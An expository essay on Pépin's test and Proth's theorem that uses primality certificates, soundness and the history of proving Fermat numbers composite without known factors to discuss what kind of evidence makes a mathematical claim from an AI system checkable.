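# Pépin's test and Proth's theorem as a model for checking mathematical claims made by AI

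## What separates a certificate from a witness and from an explanation?

Pépin's test (1877) and Proth's theorem (1878) are used to determine whether whole numbers of certain forms are prime. A prime number's only divisors are 1 and itself, while a composite number has others. A mathematician can use these results to prove that a number is composite without finding any of its other divisors, and mathematicians do not doubt the conclusion. If an AI system makes a true mathematical claim that nobody can explain, does that claim have the same standing?

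An answer depends on some distinctions that ordinary talk of "proof" blurs, and one ten-digit number is enough to introduce most of them.

### Two ways to show that a number is composite

Fermat numbers are the numbers F_n = 2^(2^n) + 1. Pierre de Fermat checked that F_0 to F_4 are prime and conjectured that all the others are too. The conjecture fails at F_5 = 4,294,967,297. As Conrad recounts in *Fermat Numbers and Their Factors*, Leonhard Euler showed that F_5 equals 641 × 6,700,417, and anyone can check this by dividing F_5 by 641.

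Calling F_5 composite means claiming that some whole number between 1 and F_5 divides it exactly. This is an existence claim, and a **witness** is an object that makes such a claim true. Here, 641 is a witness because it divides F_5.

The second way uses arithmetic modulo N, in which one divides the result of every operation by N and keeps only the remainder, so the results stay smaller than N. The notation a ≡ b (mod N) means that N divides a − b. By Fermat's little theorem, if N is prime and does not divide a, then a^(N−1) ≡ 1 (mod N).

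For N = 65 and a = 3, the theorem calls for 3^64, which takes only six squarings because each one doubles the exponent. Modulo 65, the square of 3 is 9, the square of 9 is 81, which leaves 16, and the square of 16 is 256, which leaves 61. Three more squarings leave 16, 61 and 16. The final remainder is 16 rather than 1, so 65 is not prime. The calculation does not use the factors 5 and 13. Although the 5 is easy to spot here, the method works just as well when no factor is obvious. *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate* (Pratt, 1975) gives an upper bound of 2 log₂ b multiplications for raising a number to the power b, so an exponent of twenty digits takes at most 132.

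Pépin's test is a calculation of this kind that raises 3 to a power. For F_5 it takes 31 squarings. In 1961 mathematicians used it to prove that F_14, a number of 4,933 digits, is composite. According to Conrad, nobody found a factor until 2010. For those 49 years people had a proof that F_14 has factors, but no known factor to serve as a witness.

### Certificates that are not witnesses

A **certificate** is data which, together with a fixed checking procedure, establishes that a claim is true. The factor 641 is also a certificate, with division as the procedure, which is why certificates and witnesses are so easy to confuse. Pratt tells the best-known story about a factor serving as both. At a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in 1903, Frank Cole silently multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 at the blackboard. The product was 2^67 − 1, so the audience now knew that this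 number was composite. The demonstration took a few minutes, though Cole had spent "three years of Sundays" finding the factors.

Many claims have no witness because they deny that something exists, but some of these still have good certificates. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) uses an example from graph theory, where a graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Suppose someone claims that a certain graph has no colouring in red and green in which every line joins a red point to a green one. A closed loop in the graph with an odd number of lines is a certificate for this claim, because the colours would have to alternate around the loop and the starting point would need to be both red and green.

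To call p prime is also to deny that any number between 1 and p divides it. Pratt showed that every prime nevertheless has a certificate. The certificate contains a number g such that g^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 modulo p, but g^((p−1)/q) does not for any prime q that divides p − 1. Such a g exists only if p is prime. For p = 47, g = 5 works. Since 46 = 2 × 23, the checker computes 5^46, 5^23 and 5^2, which leave remainders 1, 46 and 25 modulo 47. The checker must also be sure that 23 is prime, so the certificate includes the same kind of data for 23, then for 11 and 5, down to 2. Pratt proved that the full certificate never takes more than 4 log₂ p lines, and he wrote one for the prime 474,397,531 in 23 lines.

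In these cases a theorem has to connect the data with the claim. One theorem connects the odd loop with the absence of a colouring, and Fermat's theorem connects the remainder 16 with the claim that 65 is composite. A witness needs no such theorem, because a number with a divisor like 641 is composite by definition.

The literature does not keep these terms distinct. McConnell and colleagues use "certificate" and "witness" as synonyms. Granville (2004), in *It Is Easy to Determine Whether a Given Integer Is Prime*, and Valiant (2019), in *Primality Testing*, call a number a "witness" if its powers show that N is composite, as the powers of 3 did for 65. But to call 65 composite is to claim that it has a factor other than 1 and itself, and 3 is not such a factor, so it is better called the base of the test.

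### Soundness and the trusted base

Goldreich (2025), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, presents a proof as a game between two parties, either of which may be a person or a program. The **prover** makes a claim and supplies evidence, and the **checker** (Goldreich prefers "verifier") accepts or rejects the claim. In an earlier, more technical primer of the same title, Goldreich (2008) stresses that a checker who trusted the prover would need no proof, so the procedure has to hold up against every prover, however clever or dishonest.

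A checker has **soundness** if it never accepts a false claim, or does so only with a stated small probability. It has **completeness** if, for every true claim, there is some evidence it will accept. Fermat's little theorem shows how a checker can have one without the other. One form of the theorem is that a^N ≡ a (mod N) for every a when N is prime. Suppose a checker accepts "N is composite" whenever the prover supplies an a for which this fails. The checker is sound because the congruence never fails for a prime, but it is incomplete. Granville points out that 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes for every a, so no prover can get the checker to accept that 561 is composite. A checker that instead accepts "N is prime" whenever 2^N ≡ 2 (mod N) is unsound, because 341 = 11 × 31 passes. Unsoundness is worse than incompleteness, because an incomplete checker only leaves some true claims unaccepted, while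 unsoundness removes the reason to believe anything the checker accepts.

A standard example of the "stated small probability" comes from a test somewhat stricter than Fermat's. If N is an odd composite number, at least half of all bases show that it is composite. If a hundred bases chosen at random all fail to do so, then either N is prime or an event of probability at most 1 in 2^100 has occurred. Granville calls numbers that pass this check "industrial strength primes". The probability bound depends on the quality of the random number source, and Granville adds that a cynic may doubt whether the bases really were random.

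That doubt concerns the **trusted base**, which is everything that must be correct for a checker's acceptance to mean that the claim is true. For a check by computer, it includes the checking program, the compiler, the operating system, the processor and the connecting theorem. With a certificate, the program that found the answer no longer belongs to the trusted base. McConnell and colleagues base their case for certificates largely on this, because a search program may be long and full of errors, while the checker is often simple enough to verify. The theorem can be checked too. In *Pratt's Primality Certificates*, Wimmer and Noschinski (2013) proved the soundness and completeness of Pratt's system in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a fully written-out proof. Users of their version no longer depend on having read Pratt's argument correctly, but they do depend on the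 proof assistant.

### Two senses of "short"

Mathematicians like certificates to be short, which can mean that the data is short or that the check takes little time. The glossary entry *certificate of primality* in the Prime Pages, a reference site on prime numbers, is closer to the first sense. It says that a certificate should be short, or at least much shorter than the original computation. By that standard, trying all possible divisors of a prime produces no certificate, since a sceptic would have to try them all again. Granville defines "short" by the time the check takes.

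Cole's two factors make a short certificate that is quick to check. For a large Fermat number, a certificate can be short but take a long time to check. The certificate that F_24 is composite has length zero, because the index 24 fixes the number, the base is always 3, and Pépin's theorem specifies the test. The checker must do 2^24 − 1 = 16,777,215 squarings of numbers with about five million digits, and each squaring needs the result of the one before. At one squaring a second, this takes 194 days.

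Goldreich describes a way of rewriting proofs in a longer, redundant form so that a checker can read just three bits at random places and still reject a false claim with probability 0.49. Repeating the check makes the chance of accepting a false claim as small as we like.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, measures time against the length of the input, which for a number is how many digits it has. Bornemann (2003), in *PRIMES Is in P*, illustrates the difference between a number's size and its length by noting that the universe has about 10^79 atoms, but writing that number takes only 80 digits. A method runs in **polynomial time** if, on an input with d digits, it takes at most c·d^A steps for some fixed c and A. School multiplication qualifies because it takes roughly d² steps. Trial division does not, because testing a prime N means trying divisors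 up to the square root of N, which is something like 10^50 divisors when N has a hundred digits.

Polynomial time describes how running time grows with the length of the input and doesn't guarantee a short wait. The computation for F_24 took 194 days, even though its running time is polynomial in the length of F_24, because F_24 is very long.

### Deciding and finding

A type of yes-or-no question belongs to the class **NP** (nondeterministic polynomial) if every "yes" has a certificate that a checker can verify in polynomial time. It belongs to **coNP** if every "no" has such a certificate. "Is N composite?" belongs to both classes, because a factor certifies a "yes" and Pratt's certificates certify a "no", which means that N is prime. In 1975, Pratt knew of hardly any other problem that had short proofs for both answers but no known fast method of solution.

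In 2002, Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found an algorithm that determines in polynomial time, without randomness, whether a number is prime or composite (*PRIMES is in P*, 2004). Strictly speaking, neither answer has needed a certificate since then, because a checker can run the algorithm on N alone. For other problems, a negative answer can be harder to certify. If a system of equations has a solution in whole numbers, that solution serves as a certificate. If it has none, Goldreich reports, it is widely believed that no certificate of the NP kind exists in general.

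The 2002 algorithm decides whether N is composite without finding a factor. Bornemann traces the distinction between these two tasks to Carl Friedrich Gauss, who wrote in 1801 of one of his own methods that "it does not produce the factors of composite numbers". Nobody has published a polynomial-time method for finding factors on an ordinary computer. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives about 2^(d^(1/3)) steps for the fastest method known at the time.

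A primality test can quickly show that a number is composite without helping to find a factor. In other problems, deciding whether a solution exists does help to find one. Dawar (2011) notes in *Complexity Theory* that binary search can often turn a fast method for deciding into a fast method for finding the best value. The same approach would work for factoring if a program could quickly answer "Does N have a factor between 2 and k?" for every k. The smallest factor of F_5 cannot exceed 65,536, so sixteen such questions, each halving the range, would lead to 641. A primality test answers the question only for the whole range, so learning that N is composite doesn't show which half to search next.

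### What an explanation adds

An **explanation** is an account that lets a person see why a claim is true. Euler first published the factors of F_5 without comment, which gave a certificate that it is composite, and supplied the explanation only later, when he described how he had found them. Unlike certificates, explanations come in degrees. Dividing F_5 by 641 shows, to a limited extent, why F_5 is composite, though not why 641 divides it, and it still explains more than watching 31 squarings end in the wrong remainder.

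None of this affects checking procedures, which are, as Goldreich puts it, oblivious to beauty and insightfulness. The extreme case is the zero-knowledge proof, a randomised exchange between prover and checker that convinces the checker that the claim is true but reveals nothing else.

McConnell and colleagues require the user to understand why the certificate proves the answer correct. In the colouring example, the user has to see that an odd loop rules out a colouring. The user need not know that every uncolourable graph contains such a loop, or how the program found this one, and the program may be too complicated for the user to follow. An AI system can act as the prover under these conditions, and its opacity is no objection to the result. But people could rely on the compositeness of F_14 between 1961 and 2010 because Pépin's theorem establishes what the squarings prove and because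 anyone with a computer and enough time could repeat them. A claim from an AI system can be relied on in the same way only if it comes with an established reason why its evidence proves the claim and a check that others can repeat.

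## How do Pépin's test and Proth's theorem decide whether a number is prime?

A Proth number is a number N = k·2^m + 1 in which k is odd and smaller than 2^m. Both 41 = 5·2^3 + 1 and 57 = 7·2^3 + 1 are Proth numbers, and so is every Fermat number, with k = 1 and m = 2^n. François Proth announced in 1878 that such an N is prime if and only if some whole number a satisfies

a^((N−1)/2) ≡ −1 (mod N).

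A remainder of −1 means the same as a remainder of N − 1, since the two differ by N.

In this form of the theorem, a failure with one base is inconclusive, because another base might still succeed. In practice, people use a short calculation to choose a base for which failure proves the number composite, just as success proves it prime. The two proofs are quite different.

### Why a remainder of −1 proves that N is prime

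Suppose that a satisfies the congruence, and let q be any prime factor of N. To prove that N is prime, it is enough to show that q is larger than √N. Two factors larger than √N would have a product larger than N, so if N were composite, it would have a prime factor no larger than √N.

The proof uses the order of a modulo q, which is the smallest positive exponent d with a^d ≡ 1 (mod q). The powers of a repeat with period d, so a^e ≡ 1 exactly when d divides e. Since q divides N, Proth's congruence also holds modulo q. Its exponent (N−1)/2 equals k·2^(m−1), so

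a^(k·2^(m−1)) ≡ −1 (mod q), and, after squaring, a^(k·2^m) ≡ 1 (mod q).

So d divides k·2^m. It does not divide k·2^(m−1), because −1 and 1 are different modulo an odd prime. These two exponents differ only by a factor of 2, so 2^m divides d. By Fermat's little theorem, a^(q−1) ≡ 1 (mod q), so d also divides q − 1. Therefore 2^m divides q − 1, and q is larger than 2^m.

Finally, k is at most 2^m − 1, so N is at most 2^(2m) − 2^m + 1, which is less than 2^(2m). Therefore √N is less than 2^m, which is less than q. Every prime factor of N is thus greater than √N, so N is prime.

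The proof fails if k is too large. For example, 15 = 7·2 + 1 has k = 7, which is larger than 2^m = 2. Since 14 ≡ −1 (mod 15), we also have 14^7 ≡ −1 (mod 15), even though 15 = 3 × 5 is not prime. Here the argument shows only that the prime factors of 15 are larger than 2. Conrad points out that most odd numbers, and even most primes, lack the special form that Proth's theorem requires.

### Why any other remainder can prove that N is composite

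Euler's criterion covers the other outcome. Let p be an odd prime and let a be an integer that p does not divide. We say that a is a square modulo p if some integer b satisfies b² ≡ a (mod p). Then a^((p−1)/2) is congruent to 1 modulo p if a is a square modulo p, and to −1 if it is not.

To see why, write x for a^((p−1)/2). By Fermat's little theorem x² ≡ 1, so p divides (x − 1)(x + 1). A prime that divides a product divides one of its factors, so x is 1 or −1 modulo p. If a ≡ b², then x ≡ b^(p−1) ≡ 1. Exactly half of the numbers from 1 to p − 1 are squares modulo p, because b and −b have the same square. A polynomial equation of degree (p−1)/2 has at most (p−1)/2 solutions modulo a prime, so the squares are the only values of a that give 1, and the other half give −1.

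This proves the rest of Proth's theorem, which is that a suitable base exists if N is prime. In fact, half of all bases work. It also shows that a failed test is conclusive when the base a could not be a square modulo N if N were prime. For such a base, a prime N must give a remainder of −1, so any other remainder proves that N is composite.

The **Jacobi symbol**, written (a/N), identifies these bases. For an odd prime p, the symbol (a/p) is 1 if a is a nonzero square modulo p, −1 if it is not a square, and 0 if p divides a. For an odd composite N, (a/N) is the product of the symbols for the prime factors of N, with repeated factors included each time they occur. The theorem of quadratic reciprocity lets one compute the symbol without knowing those factors. If a and N are odd, positive and have no common factor, then (a/N) = (N/a), except that the sign changes when both numbers leave remainder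 3 when divided by 4. Since (N/a) depends only on the remainder when N is divided by a, one can keep swapping and reducing until the numbers are tiny. A separate rule handles factors of 2.

The complete procedure is therefore to find a base a with (a/N) = −1 and compute the residue a^((N−1)/2) modulo N. If the residue is N − 1, N is prime; otherwise, N is composite. Prime-Wiki's *Fermat number* gives this procedure as a form of Proth's theorem. The search for a base can fail only if N is a perfect square, like the Proth numbers 9, 25 and 49, because the symbol is then never −1. A program can first check whether N is a perfect square.

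Conrad's example of N = 31,489 = 123·2^8 + 1 shows how the symbol reduces the work of finding a base. Raising 2, 3 or 5 to the power (N − 1)/2 gives 1 modulo N, which settles nothing, but raising 7 to that power gives −1, which proves N prime. Reciprocity lets us find 7 without computing any large powers, because N leaves remainder 3 on division by 7, and 3 is not one of the nonzero squares modulo 7, which are 1, 2 and 4.

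### 41 and 57 by hand

To test N = 41, we can try base 3. Since 41 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, (3/41) = (41/3). Dividing 41 by 3 leaves remainder 2, which is not a square modulo 3, so the symbol is −1 and base 3 will show whether 41 is prime.

The exponent is (41 − 1)/2 = 20. Modulo 41, 3^2 ≡ 9 and 3^4 ≡ 81 ≡ −1, so 3^8 ≡ 1 and 3^16 ≡ 1. Then 3^20 = 3^16 × 3^4 ≡ −1, so 41 is prime. By the proof above, any prime factor of 41 must be 1 more than a multiple of 8, and so larger than 8. If 41 were composite, it would have a prime factor no larger than √41, which is about 6.4.

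Base 5 is suitable for N = 57 because (5/57) = (57/5) = (2/5) = −1. The exponent is 28 = 16 + 8 + 4. Modulo 57, 5^2 ≡ 25 and 5^4 ≡ 625 ≡ −2. Squaring twice more gives 5^8 ≡ 4 and 5^16 ≡ 16. Therefore 5^28 ≡ 16 · 4 · (−2) = −128 ≡ 43.

If 57 were prime, the remainder would have been 56. So 57 is composite, and the calculation has reached that conclusion without producing 3 or 19. (The 43 is not a factor either.)

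### Pépin's test

For Fermat numbers there is no need to search for a base, because 3 works for every F_n with n ≥ 1. For these n, the exponent 2^n is even, so 2^(2^n) is a power of 4 and leaves remainder 1 on division by 3. Hence F_n = 2^(2^n) + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 3. It also leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, so quadratic reciprocity gives (3/F_n) = (F_n/3) = (2/3) = −1.

That turns Proth's theorem into **Pépin's test**: for n ≥ 1, F_n is prime if and only if

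3^((F_n−1)/2) ≡ −1 (mod F_n).

The exponent is 2^(2^n − 1), so the test consists of starting with 3 and squaring 2^n − 1 times. For F_2 = 17, the three squarings leave remainders of 9, 13 and 16. Since 16 ≡ −1 (mod 17), 17 is prime. Cook (2018), in *Searching for Fermat primes*, runs the test in a few lines of Python and confirms fairly quickly that F_1 to F_4 are prime and F_5 to F_14 are not.

*The Twenty-Fourth Fermat Number Is Composite* (Crandall, Mayer and Papadopoulos, 2001) reports that Théophile Pépin himself used base 5. According to Prime-Wiki's *Pépin's test*, Proth proposed base 3 a year later but could not give a complete proof, and Édouard Lucas supplied one.

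Base 2 would be useless because, by definition, 2^(2^n) ≡ −1 (mod F_n). The next squaring gives 1, and so does every later one, whether F_n is prime or composite. kenta (2018), in *[kujswynr] Revisiting Fermat 20*, timed the effect on F_20. Raising 2 to the power F_20 − 1 took about ten seconds, while a test that showed F_20 to be composite took nearly five hours on the same computer.

### What each outcome leaves for a checker

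If N is prime, a successful base is a very short certificate of its primality. For 31,489, the number 7 is enough. A checker raises the base to the power (N−1)/2 modulo N and compares the result with N − 1. It can ignore the Jacobi symbol, because any base that gives N − 1 proves that a Proth number is prime.

If N is composite, the prover can publish the base and the residue, but nobody can tell whether the residue is correct by looking at it. Readers must either trust the computation or repeat it, unless they also have a factor of N.

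Repeating the computation takes the same work for a prime as for a composite, but errors affect the two cases differently. Only one of the N possible remainders, N − 1, indicates a prime, and a random machine error has practically no chance of producing it. An error in testing a prime would therefore almost certainly make it look composite. If the number is composite, a wrong remainder looks just like the right one and leads to the same verdict.

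Raphael Robinson faced this problem in the early 1950s, when he programmed primality tests for the SWAC, an early computer in Los Angeles. Most of his runs tested Mersenne numbers, which have the form 2^n − 1. Lucas had devised a similar test for them in which a prime leaves the remainder 0. Robinson reported in 1954 that the machine printed a long string of zeros for a prime and an apparently random sequence of digits for a composite. He accepted a remainder only after the machine had produced it twice, on different days.

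The SWAC also showed that five remainders others had published earlier, for n = 101, 103, 109, 137 and 167, were wrong. All five Mersenne numbers are composite, as the earlier work had concluded, but its calculations did not prove it. Anyone judging a claim by an AI system can face the same problem, because a correct answer does not show whether the proof offered for it is sound.

### How Pratt's certificates differ

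Proth's theorem certifies only primes of a special form. Pratt's certificates cover every prime p, but they need more data, namely all the prime factors of p − 1 and a certificate for each.

Proth's theorem requires less than a Pratt certificate, as the prime 41 shows. Base 3 proves 41 prime by Proth's theorem but cannot serve in a Pratt certificate, because 3^(40/5) = 3^8 leaves 1 modulo 41. Base 6 works in a Pratt certificate because 6^40 leaves 1, while 6^20 leaves 40 and 6^8 leaves 10. Since 40 = 2^3 × 5, the certificate must also include a proof that 5 is prime. Proth's theorem needs only the factor 2^3, which already exceeds √41, so it doesn't require factoring k (here 5) or proving anything about its factors.

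For a Fermat prime F_n, Pépin's test and Pratt's method coincide. The only prime factor of F_n − 1 is 2, so the single congruence 3^((F_n − 1)/2) ≡ −1 (mod F_n) satisfies all of Pratt's conditions.

Wimmer and Noschinski also give a machine-checked proof that a certificate never needs more than 6 log₂ p − 4 lines, a slightly looser bound than Pratt's. For a 100-digit prime, that is fewer than 2,000 lines. Producing a certificate is the hard part, because someone must first factor p − 1. For a Proth number, the formula already shows the part of the factorisation that Proth's theorem needs.

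The factors of a composite number likewise don't help a person who cannot find them. Several times, mathematicians have known for long periods from a test that a Fermat number was composite without knowing any of its factors.

### From F_7 to F_33

J. C. Morehead proved F_7 composite in 1905, and he and A. E. Western proved F_8 composite in 1909. The calculations, done by hand, took 127 squarings modulo a 39-digit number for F_7 and 255 squarings modulo a 78-digit number for F_8. Robinson later confirmed both remainders. The factors were found only decades after the proofs. *Factorization of the Tenth Fermat Number* (Brent, 1999) dates the factorisation of F_7 to 1970 and that of F_8, by Brent and John Pollard, to 1980.

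The gap for F_10 was much shorter. Robinson's program proved it composite in February 1952, and in January 1953 a version recoded by Emma Lehmer gave the same remainder. Later that year John Selfridge found the factor 45,592,577. Robinson wrote that this confirmed his result but in a sense made it obsolete before he submitted it.

| Number | Decimal digits | Squarings in the test | Proved composite by the test | First factor found |
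|---|---|---|---|---|
| F_7 | 39 | 127 | 1905 | 1970 |
| F_8 | 78 | 255 | 1909 | 1980 |
| F_10 | 309 | 1,023 | 1952 | 1953 |
| F_14 | 4,933 | 16,383 | 1961 | 2010 |
| F_20 | 315,653 | 1,048,575 | published 1988 | none known |
| F_22 | 1,262,612 | 4,194,303 | published 1995 | 2010 |
| F_24 | 5,050,446 | 16,777,215 | 1999 | none known |

Pépin's test is often a last resort, as the gaps in the table show. After testing F_14 on an IBM 7090, Selfridge and Hurwitz estimated in *Fermat Numbers and Mersenne Numbers* that testing F_17 would take 128 full weeks of machine time, and they advised looking for small factors instead. By the early 1980s mathematicians had proved every Fermat number from F_5 to F_32 composite except F_20, F_22, F_24, F_28 and F_31. They later found small factors of F_28 and F_31, but needed Pépin's test for the other three.

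Jeff Young and Duncan Buell tested F_20. Two teams independently tested F_22 and got the same remainder. Crandall and colleagues tested F_24 with separate programs on two machines, and the results also agreed. In *jnkmswd parallelizable verification of*, kenta (2018) later reproduced their final residue. The F_24 computation took about half a year, according to the mathematician Aiichi Yamasaki.

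Crandall and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from Young and Buell, said such a computation yields a "one-bit answer". This is literally true because, in binary, F_n − 1 is a 1 followed by 2^n zeros, and every other possible residue is smaller. If the residue is written with 2^n + 1 binary digits, the first digit is therefore 1 if F_n is prime and 0 if it is not.

Before Pépin's test was run on F_24, searches had already ruled out prime factors up to roughly 10^20. From this, Crandall and colleagues estimated a probability below 1 in 100,000 that the number was prime. The estimate treats the Fermat numbers as if they behaved randomly, and nobody counted it as a proof. Months of squaring then proved that F_24 is composite.

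As of late 2026, F_20 and F_24 are the only Fermat numbers that are known to be composite but have no known factor. MathWorld's *Fermat Number* lists only these two, and FermatSearch, a volunteer project that looks for factors of Fermat numbers, gave the same count in January 2026. Among composite Fermat numbers, only F_5 to F_11 have been completely factored.

The smallest undecided case is F_33, which has 2,585,827,973 digits. In 2001 Crandall and colleagues observed that each step up in n had taken about three years. At that pace F_33 would have been decided by about 2025, but they doubted that computers would keep improving fast enough. They also estimated that each step multiplies the work by about four, so F_33 needs about 260,000 times as much computation as F_24. The 2018 repeat of the F_24 test would have taken 70 days on a single processor core, and at that speed F_33 would take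 around 50,000 years.

A factor could settle the question much sooner, as it has for some vastly larger numbers. In December 2025, FermatSearch's *News* announced a factor of F_3,943,261. The factor has 1,187,044 digits, and the number it divides is far too large to write out or to test by repeated squaring.

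## Why does a failed test not reveal a factor?

If Pépin's test or a related test gives the wrong remainder, N lacks a property that every prime has. The argument does not use or produce a divisor of N.

A failed test still guarantees that trying every number from 2 up to √N will find a factor, and in that sense the proof is constructive. For F_24, though, √N has about 2.5 million digits, so the guarantee is of no practical use.

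It is natural to look for the step at which the proof of Fermat's little theorem breaks down. Suppose a and N have no common factor. Multiplying each of the numbers 1, 2, ..., N − 1 by a only rearranges them modulo N, so the product stays the same:

a^(N−1) · (N−1)! ≡ (N−1)! (mod N).

If N is prime, we can cancel (N−1)! and get Fermat's theorem. If N is composite, we cannot, because some of the numbers multiplied together share a factor with N. The broken step does lead to a factor, then, but only by way of a list of N − 1 numbers. The first number after 1 that shares a factor with N is its smallest prime factor, so searching the list is trial division again. Lenstra, in *Applied Number Theory*, calls the computations needed to extract a factor from the proof "completely unfeasible", even for fairly small N. His example was the 148-digit number left after dividing F_9 by its known factor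 2,424,833. A computer could easily prove this number composite, but when Lenstra wrote, nobody knew a factor of it. (Mathematicians have since factored F_9 completely.)

### What extra knowledge would be enough

The order of 5 modulo 57 is 18, so 5^18 is the first power of 5 to leave remainder 1 when divided by 57. Halving the exponent gives 5^9 ≡ 20, so 20² ≡ 1 and 57 divides 20² − 1 = 19 × 21. Since 57 divides neither 19 nor 21, each must share a factor greater than 1 with 57. The greatest common divisors are gcd(19, 57) = 19 and gcd(21, 57) = 3, which gives 57 = 3 × 19. Euclid's algorithm finds greatest common divisors quickly even for very long numbers.

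The same steps work for any N once we have a nontrivial square root of 1, which is a number x with x² ≡ 1 (mod N) that is neither 1 nor −1 modulo N. Primes have no such roots. Every odd number with at least two different prime factors has them, but they are hard to find.

Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding orders on an ordinary computer, but Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm does it on a quantum computer. The rest of his factoring method is the arithmetic just done for 57. A base fails if its order is odd or if raising it to half its order gives −1 modulo N. When N is odd and has at least two different prime factors, a random base that shares no factor with N succeeds at least half the time.

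Knowing the order of an element modulo N does not always give a factor of N. For every Fermat number F_n, 2^(2^n) ≡ −1 (mod F_n), so the order of 2 modulo F_n is exactly 2^(n+1). This order gives no factor because the half-way power, 2^(2^n), is −1.

This order does narrow the search. Conrad uses it to prove Euler's result that every prime factor of F_n is 1 more than a multiple of 2^(n+1), which Lucas improved to 2^(n+2) for n ≥ 2. For F_5, the first two primes of Lucas's form are 257 and 641, and 641 divides F_5. For F_24, the condition leaves one candidate in every 67,108,864 numbers, which is still far too many to try. The condition follows from the form of F_n alone, so it would hold even if F_n were prime, and the residue from Pépin's test does not narrow the search further.

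### When a factor does fall out

The Miller–Rabin test looks for nontrivial square roots of 1 along the way. Write N − 1 = s·2^h with s odd, compute a^s modulo N, and square the result h times to reach a^(N−1). As Herman and Soltys (2008), in *A polytime proof of correctness of the Rabin-Miller algorithm*, set it out, the test can reject N in two ways:

- The final value is not 1, so N fails Fermat's test.
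- The final value is 1, but the last value before the 1s begin is not −1. That value is a nontrivial square root of 1.

Only the second kind of rejection gives a factor. For N = 341 and a = 2, we have 340 = 85·2^2 and 2^85 ≡ 32 (mod 341). Squaring gives 32² = 1024 ≡ 1 (mod 341), so 32 is a square root of 1 other than ±1. The factors of 341 are therefore gcd(32 − 1, 341) = 31 and gcd(32 + 1, 341) = 11.

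Base 2 also factors 561. Here 560 = 35·2^4, and the values are 263, 166, 67, 1 and 1. Since 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561, we get the factors gcd(66, 561) = 33 and gcd(68, 561) = 17. 561 is a Carmichael number, a composite that passes Fermat's test for every base that shares no factor with it. When the Miller–Rabin test rejects a Carmichael number with such a base, the rejection must be of the second kind, which reveals a factor, so these numbers are among the easiest composites to factor.

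A nontrivial square root of 1 can appear only if a^(N−1) ≡ 1 (mod N), and most composites fail this condition for almost every base a. Let N be the product of two different odd primes p and q, and let g be the greatest common divisor of p − 1 and q − 1. Exactly g of the p − 1 nonzero remainders modulo p satisfy x^(N−1) ≡ 1 (mod p), and the same count holds modulo q. Of the bases that share no factor with N, the proportion that pass Fermat's test is therefore g²/((p−1)(q−1)). For 341 = 11 × 31, g is 10 and the proportion is a third. For two random fifty-digit primes, g is usually small, and the proportion is so close to zero that a randomly chosen base will almost certainly fail.

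When N fails Fermat's test, the greatest common divisor of N and a^(N−1) − 1 can still reveal a factor. It does so if a^(N−1) leaves remainder 1 modulo one prime factor p of N but not modulo another, q. The test of 57 in the previous section ended with 5^28 ≡ 43 (mod 57), and gcd(42, 57) = 3. But this works only because 3 is so small that every even power of 5 leaves remainder 1 modulo 3. For a large prime p, only gcd(N − 1, p − 1) of the p − 1 possible nonzero remainders of a modulo p make a^(N−1) leave remainder 1.

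Looking for a factor by taking a greatest common divisor already fails for F_5. Since F_n − 1 is a power of 2, Pépin's test is the Miller–Rabin test with base 3, except that it stops one squaring earlier. Repeatedly squaring 3 never gives 1 modulo either prime factor of F_5, 641 or 6,700,417. Subtracting 1 from any of the results therefore gives a number whose greatest common divisor with F_5 is 1, so the test gives no factor.

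### How AKS loses the factor

One might suspect that tests based on a single power simply discard too much. The algorithm of Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena, known as AKS, starts from a condition that contains far more information. If a and N have no common factor, then N is prime if and only if

(X + a)^N ≡ X^N + a (mod N),

where the congruence compares the two polynomials coefficient by coefficient. When N is composite, the full expansion on the left reveals a factor. For N = 15 and a = 1, the coefficients of X and X^2 are 15 and 105, both multiples of 15, but the coefficient of X^3 is 455, which leaves 5. The exponent 3 is a factor of 15. In general, any exponent strictly between 0 and N whose coefficient does not vanish modulo N shares a factor with N.

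The full expansion has N + 1 coefficients, too many to compute for a large N. AKS instead works modulo X^r − 1 for a small r, which adds together all coefficients whose exponents differ by a multiple of r and leaves only r sums. A wrong sum still proves that N is composite, but it no longer shows which exponent caused the error.

The complete algorithm checks in turn whether N is a perfect power, whether it shares a factor with any number up to r, and whether the shortened congruence fails for any of a limited set of values of a. If any answer is yes, N is composite, but only the first two checks produce a factor. The theorem behind the algorithm is that a number passing all three is prime. Agrawal and colleagues proved a running time of about d^7.5 for a number with d digits, ignoring logarithmic factors, and Lenstra and Carl Pomerance later modified the algorithm to reduce the exponent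 to 6.

Primality is therefore in P, the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. Nobody has proved that factoring lacks a comparable algorithm.

### Could a better proof supply the factor?

Existing proofs that N is composite give no quick way to find a factor, but perhaps a more careful proof would. Bounded arithmetic, which studies theories that allow only restricted forms of induction, makes this question precise. The theory PV_1 has a symbol for every polynomial-time algorithm and allows induction only for properties that such algorithms can decide. A somewhat stronger theory, S^1_2, adds a form of induction for properties in NP.

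Some proofs in these theories can guarantee that an efficient algorithm exists. Jeřábek (2019), in *Factoring and bounded arithmetic*, states Samuel Buss's basic witnessing theorem. Suppose S^1_2 proves that for every x there is a y satisfying φ(x, y), where φ is a Σ^b_1 formula, roughly a condition in NP. Then there is a polynomial-time function f such that φ(x, f(x)) holds for every x.

Herman and Soltys apply such a theorem to Fermat's little theorem in V^1, a counterpart of S^1_2 that works with strings. By the contrapositive of Fermat's theorem, if 1 ≤ a < N and a^(N−1) is not 1 modulo N, then N has a divisor d with 1 < d < N. If V^1 proved this, a polynomial-time function would compute d from a and N. Every composite that is not a Carmichael number fails the Fermat test for at least half of all bases, and Carmichael numbers can be factored in probabilistic polynomial time. A V^1 proof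 of Fermat's theorem would therefore give a probabilistic polynomial-time factoring algorithm and break RSA encryption. Herman and Soltys take this as a reason to believe that V^1 has no such proof, but they note that nobody has shown this.

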